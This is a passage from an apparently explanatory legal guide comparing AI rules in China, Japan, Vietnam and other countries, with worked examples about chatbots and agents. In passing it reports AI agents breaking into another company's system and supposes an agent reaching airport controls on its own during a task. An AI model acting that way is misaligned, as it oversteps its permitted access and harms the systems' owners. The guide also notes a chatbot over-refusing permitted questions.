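解 and colleagues describe China's binding AI rules as a series of departmental rules for different uses, beginning with recommendation algorithms in 2022. None of the binding rules discussed here has a category for frontier models or uses training compute as a criterion. A general AI law could add such a category.

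On July 31, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, promised to speed up work on a national AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). An official from the commission spoke at a press conference on November 3, and the next day 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that the country would accelerate basic, comprehensive AI legislation. It also reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

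China doesn't seem close to passing an AI law. On November 4, leaders of the national legislature's Standing Committee heard reports on drafts about water, Antarctica, cross-border corruption and several other subjects. The list in 新华社's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) contains no AI law, although it includes an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Standing Committee normally reads a new law three times before voting, so companies should have some warning.

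In early December 2026, the instruments discussed here had the following status.

| Instrument | Trigger | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Service for the mainland public; filing or registration if it has public opinion attributes | Yes |
| Safety standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Assessment for filing or registration | Recommended, but important in practice |
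| Ethics review measures (2023) | Listed kinds of research | Yes |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | None | Creates no specific company duty |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | None | No |
| Measures on human-like interaction (2026) | Service that imitates human interaction | Yes |
| Notice on devices with agents (2026) | Agent installed on a phone or other telecom device | Yes, through network-access approval |
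| Ministries' opinions on agents (2026) | None | Mainly policy guidance |
| Industry pact on agents (2026) | Joining the pact | No |
| Revised internet information rules | Online information service | Not yet, still a draft in July |
| General AI law | Not settled | Not yet |

### Example: a small public chatbot

Suppose a startup in Hangzhou trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and offers it as a free gardening chatbot. By the formula used earlier, training took 2.4 × 10^22 operations, about 1/4,000 of South Korea's compute threshold.

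The chatbot generates text for the mainland public, so the Measures apply. Although it is meant to give advice on tomatoes, users can type anything, and some will ask about politics. The startup should therefore assume that the phrase about public opinion covers the chatbot, unless the local office of the CAC says otherwise. Because the startup trained the model itself, the chatbot must be filed.

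The startup then prepares the three question banks and tests the model. In a sample of 1,000 answers, human checkers accept 930 and the software accepts 915, so the model passes both checks. It also passes the next test, refusing 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), which is just over the limit. The startup has to make the model less cautious, perhaps by training it on more examples of acceptable questions about Chinese history, and test it again.

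All this is a lot of work for a startup offering a gardening chatbot. The startup could avoid most of it by calling a filed model through an API and registering the application, but it would then depend on another company's model and prices. China's rules therefore give small companies a reason to build on large companies' models.

After launch, the startup has to display the model's name and filing number. If it later replaces the model with a much larger one, it should repeat the safety assessment internally, according to the standard.

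### Example: a very large model used only in-house

Suppose a lab in Beijing trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times South Korea's threshold. Only the lab's staff can use the model, which works as a team of agents that write code, run experiments and look for weaknesses in the lab's own software.

The lab doesn't have to file the model, because the lab offers nothing to the public. The standard's tests don't apply either, since the standard defines a generative AI service as one for the public. The November notice on devices doesn't apply because no phone is involved. The rules on human-like interaction would apply only if the lab offered the model as a companion.

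Ethics review is the most likely source of a duty. The lab's committee would have to decide whether the agents count as a highly autonomous decision system for situations with safety risks. It could decide that they don't, because they only write software. A stricter committee might cite the agents' search for weaknesses and ask for the outside experts' review. The general parts of the Cybersecurity Law would also require the lab to secure its network. None of these rules requires the lab to measure how well the agents can attack other computers or to report the result to the state.

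The lab would not have to file the model even if one of the agents broke into another company's system, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, because the Measures would apply only once the lab offered the model to the public.

That point can come before an official launch. A trial with invited strangers could count as an offer to the public, and selling API access to any business that asks almost certainly would. If the lab uses the large model to train a small public chatbot (distillation), it has to file the chatbot but can keep using the large model without filing it.

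## What Japan asks of AI developers without a threshold

Japan's AI law has no threshold for size, risk or public use, so unlike China's filing rules, it covers even models that developers never release. But it doesn't require developers to make their models safe.

Japan's Act No. 53 of 2025, usually called the AI Promotion Act, came fully into force on September 1, 2025. The government supplements it with non-binding guidelines, which, unlike the Act, single out agents and the most advanced systems. In November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would add safety duties backed by penalties.

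### Who the Act covers and what they must do

The Act's official English text, published by Japanese Law Translation (2025), defines AI-related technology by its function, as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgment, and the information systems that use it. Like the definitions in South Korea and Vietnam, this covers spam filters as well as frontier models.

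Article 7 applies to a "utilization business operator", meaning anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in their own business. The supermarket, the software company that built its shopping assistant and the lab that trained the model would all be operators. A bank that screens borrowers with its own software would also be one, though its status under South Korea's law is unclear.

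An operator has two duties under Article 7. It should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and it must cooperate with national and local government measures. What it must do to cooperate depends on what officials ask for.

In the official translation, the second duty is that businesses "must cooperate", which is firmer than the Future of Privacy Forum's "endeavor to cooperate". The translation uses "endeavor" for research institutes and citizens. The Cabinet Office's summary, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), also uses the stronger form for businesses. The difference has little practical effect because the Act has no penalty for a business that refuses.

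Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI trends and analyzes cases in which someone infringed people's rights by using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way. Based on the results, it gives businesses guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". The Act doesn't define those measures or give officials express power to inspect an office, demand documents or issue an order.

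The Act doesn't require a lab to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it in Japan. If a lab skipped the test, officials could ask about it and advise the lab to do one, but if the lab declined, the Act would give them no clear next step. The Act's duties are so light that it can cover nearly every AI system without burdening small companies, but they are just as light for the most dangerous systems.

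Japan's other laws still apply, including the criminal code, the privacy law and industry-specific laws, but they mostly deal with how people use AI. A member of a government working group said in October 2026 that the industry laws don't regulate the development and testing of models, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), published by the small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

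### The guidelines made under the Act

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all cabinet ministers belong to, adopted them on December 19, 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) explains that the guidelines apply to everyone involved in AI, including overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan.

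The guidelines encourage companies to match their precautions to the risk and apply them throughout a system's life. Companies should also explain where their training data came from, reduce the risk of illegal misuse, deal with unintended behavior, and consider a plan for keeping the business running if the AI fails. The guidelines set no mandatory standards and don't define the "appropriateness" in their title, so each company decides what suits its system and role.

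The *AI事業者ガイドライン* (AI Business Guidelines, 2026), a second and much longer document, gives more detail. The communications and industry ministries issued version 1.2 on March 31, 2026. The guidelines first appeared in April 2024, before the Act existed, and are also non-binding. They divide companies into developers, providers and business users, and one company can be all three. The guidelines do not apply to consumers, although companies should take precautions on their behalf.

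### Agents and advanced AI systems

The Business Guidelines define an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. According to a footnote, some degree of autonomy is enough. A coding tool that edits a program, runs the tests and tries again when they fail would therefore be an agent, even if a person approves the final version. Another footnote describes "agentic AI" as a broader concept, in which several agents make decisions and act toward a goal.

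The document separately defines an "advanced AI system". The definition comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's leadership to agree on rules for generative AI. It covers the most advanced AI systems, including state-of-the-art foundation models and generative AI systems. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many tasks.)

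This definition has no compute figure or capability test. A lab's newest flagship model clearly fits, but it is hard to tell whether a two-year-old flagship or a strong small model does. A company that guesses wrong in Japan has broken no law. South Korea's "state-of-the-art" condition is unclear in the same way, but a wrong guess matters more there because binding duties depend on it.

The Hiroshima principles call on organizations that develop advanced systems to:

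- test them before and after release, with methods such as red-teaming and both internal and independent outside testers, and fix the problems they find;
- watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse once a system is in use;
- publish what the system can do, its limits, and which uses are inappropriate;
- share information and report incidents to other companies, governments and researchers;
- adopt and disclose a policy for managing risks;
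- protect the system against intruders, both physical and online, and against their own staff.

Other principles cover labels for AI-generated content, safety research, technical standards and personal data protection. The list resembles the duties California places on large developers, but no official in Japan can enforce it.

The ministries apply the principles to all companies involved with AI, as far as appropriate, but note that some parts suit only developers of advanced systems. Their marked-up copy suggests that in March they also softened the wording, from companies "should comply with" the principles to "should act in line with" them.

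Companies can report publicly on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. By March 2026, 25 organizations, including nine Japanese companies, had done so through the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. These reports let outsiders compare what companies have promised, but each company describes its own work.

### Human approval, permissions and security

The Business Guidelines say that companies should make sure people can control an AI system, with regular and objective monitoring where the system's nature and use call for it. Companies should also consider having a person make a judgment at a suitable point instead of leaving the decision to the AI alone.

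The ministries also warn about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. As one remedy, they suggest that a person who approves an AI's assessment should first work out their own reasons for agreeing, which is a higher standard than just clicking "approve". A company could apply this by asking reviewers to write down a reason before they see the AI's explanation, at least for decisions that are hard to reverse.

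On permissions, the ministries say companies should check that the connections a system needs to other systems are set up properly. Companies should also consider controlling who can reach an advanced system, physically or online, and developers should consider tools to limit access to training data. To keep a connected robot from getting out of control, the ministries suggest "guardrail" technology, which blocks certain actions or outputs. All these passages apply to AI in general, so a company with a coding agent has to work out for itself which files, passwords and networks the agent may use.

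The ministries ask companies to take security measures that are reasonable by the technical standards of the time, and accept that no company can remove every weakness from an AI system. They also ask companies that use AI to write software to pay attention to the safety of the code. In March 2026, the communications ministry issued a separate guideline on technical defenses for large language models and the systems built on them.

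The advice on records may be the most useful for AI agents. Companies should, where reasonable, log a system's training, inputs, outputs and reasons for decisions. When deciding what to log and for how long, they should consider what they would need to find the cause of an accident, prevent another and establish who is liable. If an agent deleted a customer's database, for example, a log of its commands would show whether it had misread an instruction or followed a bad one.

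### How non-binding guidance can affect a company

Since May 2025, Japan's national government has had a guideline for buying and using generative AI, which draws on the Business Guidelines and the government's cybersecurity standards. An official who follows it could turn a recommendation into a contract term, such as a requirement to keep logs. The supplier would then have a binding duty, but only to the government body that signed the contract.

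Clifford Chance expects that if directors were accused of neglecting their duties to the company after an AI accident, having followed the December guidelines would count in their favor. This gives boards a reason to record how they considered the guidelines. The reason is weaker for foreign labs, because their directors may answer to courts outside Japan.

Japanese news outlets expected the government to name offenders publicly, but neither the Act nor the December guidelines mention this. Officials could perhaps treat naming as one of the "other necessary measures" in Article 16, though a company could object that Parliament never clearly gave them that power.

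Japan's government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024 within an existing agency for information technology. AISI has published a testing tool and guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming, and it works with similar institutes abroad. Developers can use its methods to show customers that they tested a model carefully. But the AI Promotion Act doesn't mention AISI, so the Act gives the institute no right to demand a model for testing.

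### The case for soft law and the criticism of it

The government argues that Japan needs AI to make up for its shrinking workforce, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford University ranking that put the country 12th in private AI investment. Officials hoped that light rules would attract developers. In the Business Guidelines, the ministries add that laws take time to write while AI changes quickly, and that detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation.

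The policy always left some room for binding rules. In December 2024 an expert panel concluded that the law should regulate only matters on which companies can't be expected to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The Act also requires the government to review how the Act is working and take further measures if necessary.

Critics now argue that voluntary action has fallen short, and some of the evidence comes from the government. Some businesses did not cooperate with a government investigation under Article 16, according to a working group's outline described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The outline doesn't identify the businesses or the investigation. The lack of cooperation is good evidence that officials need the power to demand information, but weaker evidence for a general safety duty, since a company can keep its test results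 secret and still test carefully.

Members of the working group made other criticisms at its first meeting on October 28, 2026. One said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others. Another noted that Article 16 deals with infringements that have already happened, and asked whether the state should be able to demand a report when an infringement is only feared. Under the current wording, officials may have no case to analyze after a near miss with a dangerous model.

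The members were also wary of overregulating. Some warned that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a rule covered them, and that a law Japan couldn't enforce abroad would burden mainly Japanese companies. Others didn't want the AI law to address every risk, since privacy and industry laws already cover many of them.

### The plan for high-performance AI

As of early December 2026, Japan has no binding category for frontier or high-impact models, but the government is preparing one. It began to change course after AI became much better at hacking. A draft revision of its AI plan in June highlighted AI-enabled cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. On July 10, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to strengthen AISI and to review the AI Promotion Act so that the government could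 evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026).

On November 11 the working group's officials presented a plan that sorted AI by performance and risks by type. Only specific risks from systems above a certain level of performance would need binding rules. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

The group's November 18 outline describes those specific risks as serious social disruption from cyberattacks, from terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or from unexpected behavior by the AI itself. The last seems to include an agent that breaks into a computer without being instructed to, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

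A provider would be covered if its AI service met two conditions:

1. The AI is capable enough to play a central role in causing serious harm.
2. People in Japan use the service to a certain extent.

The government may exempt specialized services whose design makes them low-risk. Foreign services that meet the conditions would be covered. The outline sets no figure for either condition. "High-performance AI" in these papers is unrelated to South Korea's category of the same name. Officials compared the compute thresholds in the EU and California, but one member argued that the compute needed for a given ability will fall and that the law should also measure what a model can do.

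Covered providers would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The state could issue recommendations and orders, and AISI would have a larger role. A lab that neglected its safety measures would first receive a recommendation or an order, and the state could punish it only for not complying. It is less clear whether the state could directly punish a lab for hiding a serious incident. The outline lists penalties for breaching the reporting duty among its planned provisions, but its explanation mentions penalties only for companies that ignore a request or recommendation.

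Companies that build another firm's AI into their products would generally not have the same duties if the law already secures that AI's safety. The Japanese supermarket could therefore rely on the lab behind its assistant. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers might still have these duties, because the original developer may offer no service in Japan. The working group has discussed open-weight models whose developer is unknown, but the outline doesn't settle who would be responsible for them.

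The plan would probably also not cover a powerful model that a lab uses only internally, because it regulates providers of services that people in Japan use. It would be narrower than the current Act in this respect. The November 11 papers left open how to regulate research and development, so the bill could still cover earlier stages.

Six companies gave their views to the working group on November 11. Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It wanted other countries to accept the same evaluation and report. Google opposed pre-release duties and wanted to limit incident reports mainly to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted foreign services to face the same rules as domestic ones. OpenAI Japan also took part,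 but the Cabinet Office did not publish its submission.

Google's limit would make the reporting duty easier to follow, but it would exclude near misses, from which officials can learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's proposal would give officials more warning, although a frontier lab can afford regular reports more easily than a small competitor that might later cross the threshold.

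A government panel outlined the draft bill on November 27, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese report based on Kyodo news agency coverage, adds that the bill also aims to prevent AI from getting out of control.

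Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. The maximum fine would be about 30 times South Korea's. The figures come from a small technology news site and Jiji's report doesn't include them, so it would be safer for a company to wait for the bill before relying on them.

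The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Until the new rules take effect, a developer has only the duty to cooperate under the AI Promotion Act and whatever duties its contracts and Japan's other laws impose. A lab with many Japanese users could prepare by keeping test results and incident records in a form it can give to officials, since the outline would require reports whatever threshold the government chooses.

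## Placing a system in a risk tier in Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Peru

Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Peru all sort AI by risk. Unlike Japan's current Act, such a law can place heavy duties on the provider of one system and almost none on the provider of another.

Vietnam's law is the most detailed of the four, and was the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). A company needs three documents to apply it:

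- Law No. 134/2025/QH15, in force since March 1, 2026, sets out the tiers and the main duties.
- Decree 142/2026, in force since May 1, explains how to classify a system and report an incident.
- Decision 33/2026, in force since August 15, lists the high-risk systems.

A deputy prime minister signed the list on June 30, so summaries from before July are out of date on this point. On June 5, for example, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins described the list as pending in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

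### High-risk systems in Vietnam

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a high-risk system as one that could significantly damage people's lives, health, rights or interests, the public interest or national security. From this definition alone, providers would have to guess how much damage counts as significant.

The decree replaces most of that guesswork with a list. A system is high-risk if it is on the Prime Minister's list, according to Article 6 as reproduced in Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms that only listed systems carry the heavier duties.

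Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* describes a system as high-risk if it meets at least one of three criteria: the harm it could do, its field of use, and the number of people it affects. These criteria probably only guide the government in drawing up the list of high-risk systems, so an unlisted system that meets one would still fall outside the tier.

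The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has 46 entries.

| Sector | Systems | Need outside certification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 0 | AI that grades official exams |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 | AI that stops benefit payments on suspicion of fraud |
| Healthcare | 2 | 1 | Surgical robots |
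| Banking | 2 | 0 | AI that approves or rejects large loans on its own |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification for public-interest civil cases |
| Transport | 31 | 0 | Self-driving vehicles |

A system in one of these sectors is high-risk only if it meets the conditions for its entry, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). For example, a lending program is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the loan reaches an amount set by the State Bank. The decree also has exclusions, which Tilleke & Gibbins says may keep internal systems, office-support tools and some back-end software out of the high-risk or medium-risk tier.

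Many entries apply only if nobody reviews the AI's output, so a bank could take its lending program off the list by having an officer approve each loan. The officer might accept every recommendation unread, like the South Korean recruiter who approves a list without reading the applications. The Vietnamese entry at least requires "independent approval", which such an officer arguably isn't giving.

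The list also leaves out some sensitive uses, such as hiring software, although South Korea includes hiring among its high-impact fields. The healthcare entries cover surgery and robots that treat patients, but not software that reads X-rays. By contrast, 25 of the 46 entries concern aircraft and airports, including the allocation of boarding gates.

### Medium-risk and low-risk systems

A system is medium-risk if it isn't on the list and could confuse, influence or manipulate users because they don't realize they are dealing with AI or that AI made the content. Atsumi & Sakai's *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a Japanese law firm, calls this condition broad and not clearly defined. The firm suggests checking whether the system imitates people, interacts directly with users, or offers services or content to the public.

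Two of the decree's exceptions narrow the tier. One covers tools that only make technical edits, without creating new content or changing anyone's identity. The other covers systems that neither interact with the public nor supply it with content, whether directly or through another company.

The condition is partly circular. The law separately requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI. A provider that does this well could argue that nobody is likely to be confused, so its system is low-risk. That argument might work for the supermarket's shopping assistant if every chat opened with a clear notice, but it would be weaker for a voice agent that phones customers and sounds human.

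All other systems are low-risk. Their providers don't have to notify anyone, though the law encourages developers to publish basic information. If there are signs of a violation, the provider must answer the authorities' questions.

Providers are legally responsible for classifying their systems accurately. A company that can't decide between low and medium risk would be wise to choose medium, because the extra work is modest.

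### Notifying the ministry

Before launching a medium- or high-risk system, the provider prepares a file on the system's purpose, where it will operate, whom it affects, its main input data and the measures against risk. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the provider generally doesn't have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data. If the system uses personal data, an existing privacy assessment can replace the file or form part of it.

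The provider then declares the result on the science ministry's online portal, which automatically issues an identification code for the system. No official has to approve the classification first. A provider that can't work out the tier can ask the ministry for guidance, and the ministry also offers an optional classification tool.

The portal opened on August 28, 2026, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The duty to use it had begun almost four months earlier. Companies with older systems were also supposed to file a transition notice there before June 30. Any company that missed that date should probably file now and keep a record of why it was late.

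A company that deploys the system can rely on the provider's classification. But if the company modifies the system or gives it a new purpose in a way that creates new or greater risks, it must work with the provider to reclassify the system. Viet An Law warns startups that connecting their product to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can make reclassification necessary.

### Duties for high-risk systems

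A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before launch and again after any significant change. For 40 of the listed systems, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire an assessment body. The other six need certification by a registered or recognized body.

Four of those six systems decide on benefits, budgets or people's ethnic or religious classification. The other two are a robot that treats patients without a health worker confirming each adjustment and the biometric system for court cases. Every transport system qualifies for self-assessment, even one that keeps aircraft apart without an air traffic controller's approval. This would be hard to defend if aviation regulators did not also check such systems under their own rules. In May, VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) found it unclear which organizations were licensed to carry out assessments.

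The provider must also manage risks throughout the system's use, control the quality of its training and test data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and step in. Deployers must use the system only for its stated purpose and ensure that people can intervene.

Under Article 29 of the law, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim. The deployer can then recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. A hospital buying a surgical robot therefore has reason to negotiate a right to reimbursement. Tilleke & Gibbins describes the rule as strict liability even for a fully compliant provider, although the deployer pays first. The deployer owes nothing if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, and generally nothing if the cause was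 a natural disaster or similar emergency.

If an outsider hijacks an AI system of any tier, the outsider is liable for the damage. A provider or deployer whose fault let the outsider in is jointly liable.

### Reporting serious incidents

The duty to report serious incidents applies to all three tiers. The law's definition includes near misses, but the decree's definition, as Viet An Law summarizes it, covers only events that have actually caused one of these results:

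- death or severe harm to health;
- major property damage or severe disruption of an organization's work;
- serious infringement of people's or organizations' rights;
- severe disruption of public or essential services, or an effect on national security or public order.

According to this summary, the decree sets no deadline for reporting a near miss. Reporting one anyway would be safer, because the law outranks the decree.

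The provider must send a preliminary report within 72 hours of confirming an emergency or loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents. It must then report on the remedy within 15 days of the first report. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer reports instead. Atsumi & Sakai says the 72-hour deadline covers incidents that are "urgent and uncontrolled", while Viet An Law joins the two conditions with "or". A company whose agent is out of control but has not yet caused an emergency should use the 72-hour deadline.

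Vietnam defines the start of the reporting period better than South Korea's draft notice does. The company must confirm an incident as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a full investigation. Reporting an incident doesn't count as admitting fault, which removes one reason to delay.

### Foreign providers

An early draft of the law, which VIBonline posted as *DU THAO LUAT TRI TUE NHAN TAO v2.0* (2025), covered foreign companies whose AI activities affected the market or users in Vietnam, wherever those activities took place. The final law covers foreign organizations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam".

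Atsumi & Sakai considers it unclear whether the law covers a company that serves Vietnamese customers directly from abroad, or an overseas parent that runs an AI system inside its Vietnamese subsidiary. But Article 14 requires foreign providers of high-risk systems "provided in Vietnam" to have a legal contact point there. That requirement would achieve little if the law didn't cover systems supplied from abroad, so a foreign company with Vietnamese customers should assume it is covered.

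Foreign providers of the six systems that need outside certification must have a commercial presence or an authorized representative in Vietnam, not just a contact point. The government consulted on a broader local-operations requirement in February 2026 but left it out of the final decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

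### Transition dates

| System | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| Unlisted, in operation before March 1, 2026: healthcare, education or finance | September 1, 2027 |
| Unlisted, in operation before March 1, 2026: other sectors | March 1, 2027 |
| Listed, in operation before August 15, 2026: healthcare, education or finance | September 1, 2027 |
| Listed, in operation before August 15, 2026: other sectors | March 1, 2027 |
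| Listed, launched in the six months from August 15, 2026 | March 1, 2027 |
| Unlisted, launched since March 1, 2026 | No transition period |

A surgical robot that entered service in September 2026 must therefore comply six months earlier than one that entered service in July. During the transition, the authorities can suspend an older system if they find that it could cause serious damage.

### Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Peru

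The binding texts are in Kazakh and Russian in Kazakhstan, Chinese in Taiwan, and Spanish in Peru, so a foreign company will need a local lawyer to confirm its exact duties.

**Kazakhstan.** President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in November 2025. It sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk by the damage a failure could do. It bans certain functions, such as manipulating people without their awareness and scoring them on their social behavior. It also appears to classify systems by autonomy, meaning how far they act without a person, but it is less certain whether the law restricts fully autonomous systems as such. A company selling an agent there should resolve this before launch, because an autonomy rule could cover a product whose intended use is harmless.

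**Taiwan.** The AI Basic Act, which the legislature passed in December 2025, mainly gives tasks to the government. The Ministry of Digital Affairs is responsible for a risk classification framework, and the authorities in charge of each industry are to write rules based on it. The Act leaves these agencies to decide which uses are high-risk and what providers must do about them. A bank would have to look to the financial regulator for its rules, and a hospital to the health ministry.

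**Peru.** The government issued the regulation under Law 31814 in September 2025, as Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM. It classifies uses of AI. The prohibited uses include:

- manipulating people's decisions by deception;
- autonomous lethal capability in civilian settings;
- mass surveillance without a legal basis;
- inferring sensitive personal data in ways that lead to unlawful discrimination;
- real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions;
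- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile.

Peru's high-risk uses include running critical national assets, assessing students, hiring and dismissing workers, deciding who gets social benefits, credit scoring, and certain health services. Vietnam's list omits hiring. Peru's duties take effect for private companies in stages, depending on their sector.

### Why general-purpose models fit badly into tiers

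The final version of Vietnam's law has no specific rules for general-purpose models, although drafts and early summaries described some. It sets no compute threshold for these models, gives their developers no special duties, and mentions them only in Articles 16 and 18, as technology that the state will build or fund. Under the decree, providers classify systems, and a model matters only as a component of a specific system.

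The final law also dropped a fourth class of banned "unacceptable-risk" systems, which was in the bill in November 2025, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. It instead prohibits developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as systematically deceiving people with simulated persons or events in ways that cause serious harm. An October draft, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), exempted research and testing that stayed entirely in-house. The final law lacks that exemption, but providers only have to classify a system before putting it into service, so a model still in the lab probably needs no tier.

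Classifying by use works well for a surgical robot, because its maker knows what hospitals will do with it, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a company launches a chatbot in Vietnam for writing, translation and answering questions. None of these uses is on the list, so the company classifies the chatbot as medium-risk and notifies the ministry.

A year later, a school starts using the chatbot to grade official exams. This use is on the list, although the model is the same. The school now has to notice that the risk has changed and contact the provider, which may not know about the new use. The provider of a high-risk system must ensure that its training data suits the intended purpose, but this provider chose the chatbot's data long before the school thought of using it. The school knows how the grades affect its students but can't inspect the model.

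The company could try to avoid this by classifying the chatbot according to the most dangerous use it can foresee, but then nearly all capable chatbots would be high-risk, even those that people use only to write emails. This is because someone could connect almost any of them to a listed task. Classifying by advertised purpose instead could let a provider stay in a low tier by banning sensitive uses in its terms of service without checking whether customers obey.

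Use-based tiers also depend little on what a model can do. If the company replaces the chatbot's model with one that is far better at finding security weaknesses, but people still use the chatbot for translation and email, the chatbot belongs in the same tier.

Peru's regulation has the same difficulty because it also classifies uses. Kazakhstan's risk classes depend on the consequences of failure, but a provider can't estimate those without knowing what people will use the system for. In Taiwan, each industry's authority may write sensible rules for its own field, but a general-purpose model could still have no ministry responsible for it.

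### Example: a coding agent sold in Vietnam

Suppose an American company sells Vietnamese businesses an AI agent that writes software, runs commands and uses the internet. The company trained the model and sells the agent under its own brand, so it is both developer and provider. It should assume that the law applies even though it has no office in Vietnam.

The list has no entry for software development, cybersecurity or general-purpose agents, so the agent isn't high-risk as sold. It probably isn't medium-risk either, since programmers who buy a coding agent know it is AI. It could become medium-risk if it also answered the public's questions on a customer's website under a human name.

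The company can therefore classify the agent as low-risk. It doesn't have to prepare a file, notify the ministry, assess conformity or have a contact point in Vietnam. It still has general duties to keep the system safe and deal with incidents. It would also be sensible to record why it chose the low tier.

Suppose an airport operator connects the agent to its runway light controls. The list includes AI with authority to control airport equipment that affects navigation and landing. Unlike many entries, this one applies even if a person approves the agent's actions. The airport operator has to work with the American company to reclassify the system, which then needs a conformity assessment. The American company also needs a contact point in Vietnam if it is still the provider. If the airport operator has put the system into service under its own name, the operator is a provider too.

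In that case, a person decided to connect the agent to the lights. If the agent had reached such controls by itself during a programming task, neither company would have had a reason to reclassify it beforehand.

If the agent caused major damage, the company would have to report the incident and might have to suspend the agent. Providers must also review a system's classification when a serious incident reveals a higher risk, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. But only systems on the list count as high risk, and the list would still have no entry for a coding agent, so the agent could stay in the low tier until the Prime Minister added one.

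### The case for tiers

The best argument for tiers is that small programs can do serious harm. For example, a program might stop a family's benefit payments because it suspects fraud. If it has 1,000 parameters and its developer trained it once on a million past cases, the formula for training compute gives about 6 × 10^9 operations. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 is more than 10^16 times higher, so no plausible reduction would cover the program. In Vietnam, the program is high-risk and needs outside certification if it stops payments without an independent check first.

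Tiers also match the safeguards to the harm, so the maker of a spam filter has almost nothing to do. For the benefits program, it makes sense to check the data for errors and ensure that an official can reverse its decisions, but there is no point in testing whether it could help someone build a weapon. Vietnam's duties for high-risk systems include data checks and human control.

These advantages depend on the list covering the right uses. A hiring program can do as much harm as a lending program, and both need very little compute, but Vietnam's list includes only the lending program. The Prime Minister can fill such gaps by decision, without a new statute. Adding a known use such as hiring is fairly easy, but a general-purpose agent is harder to deal with because officials would first have to decide which of its possible uses to list.

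## Rules planned in Australia, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Canada and India

The rules in Australia, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Canada and India are still plans, bills or voluntary guidelines, so a lab can't yet check whether its newest model has safety duties there. Australia has recently gone furthest in committing to binding rules, but it has not yet defined which companies they will cover.

### Australia's plan of November 2026

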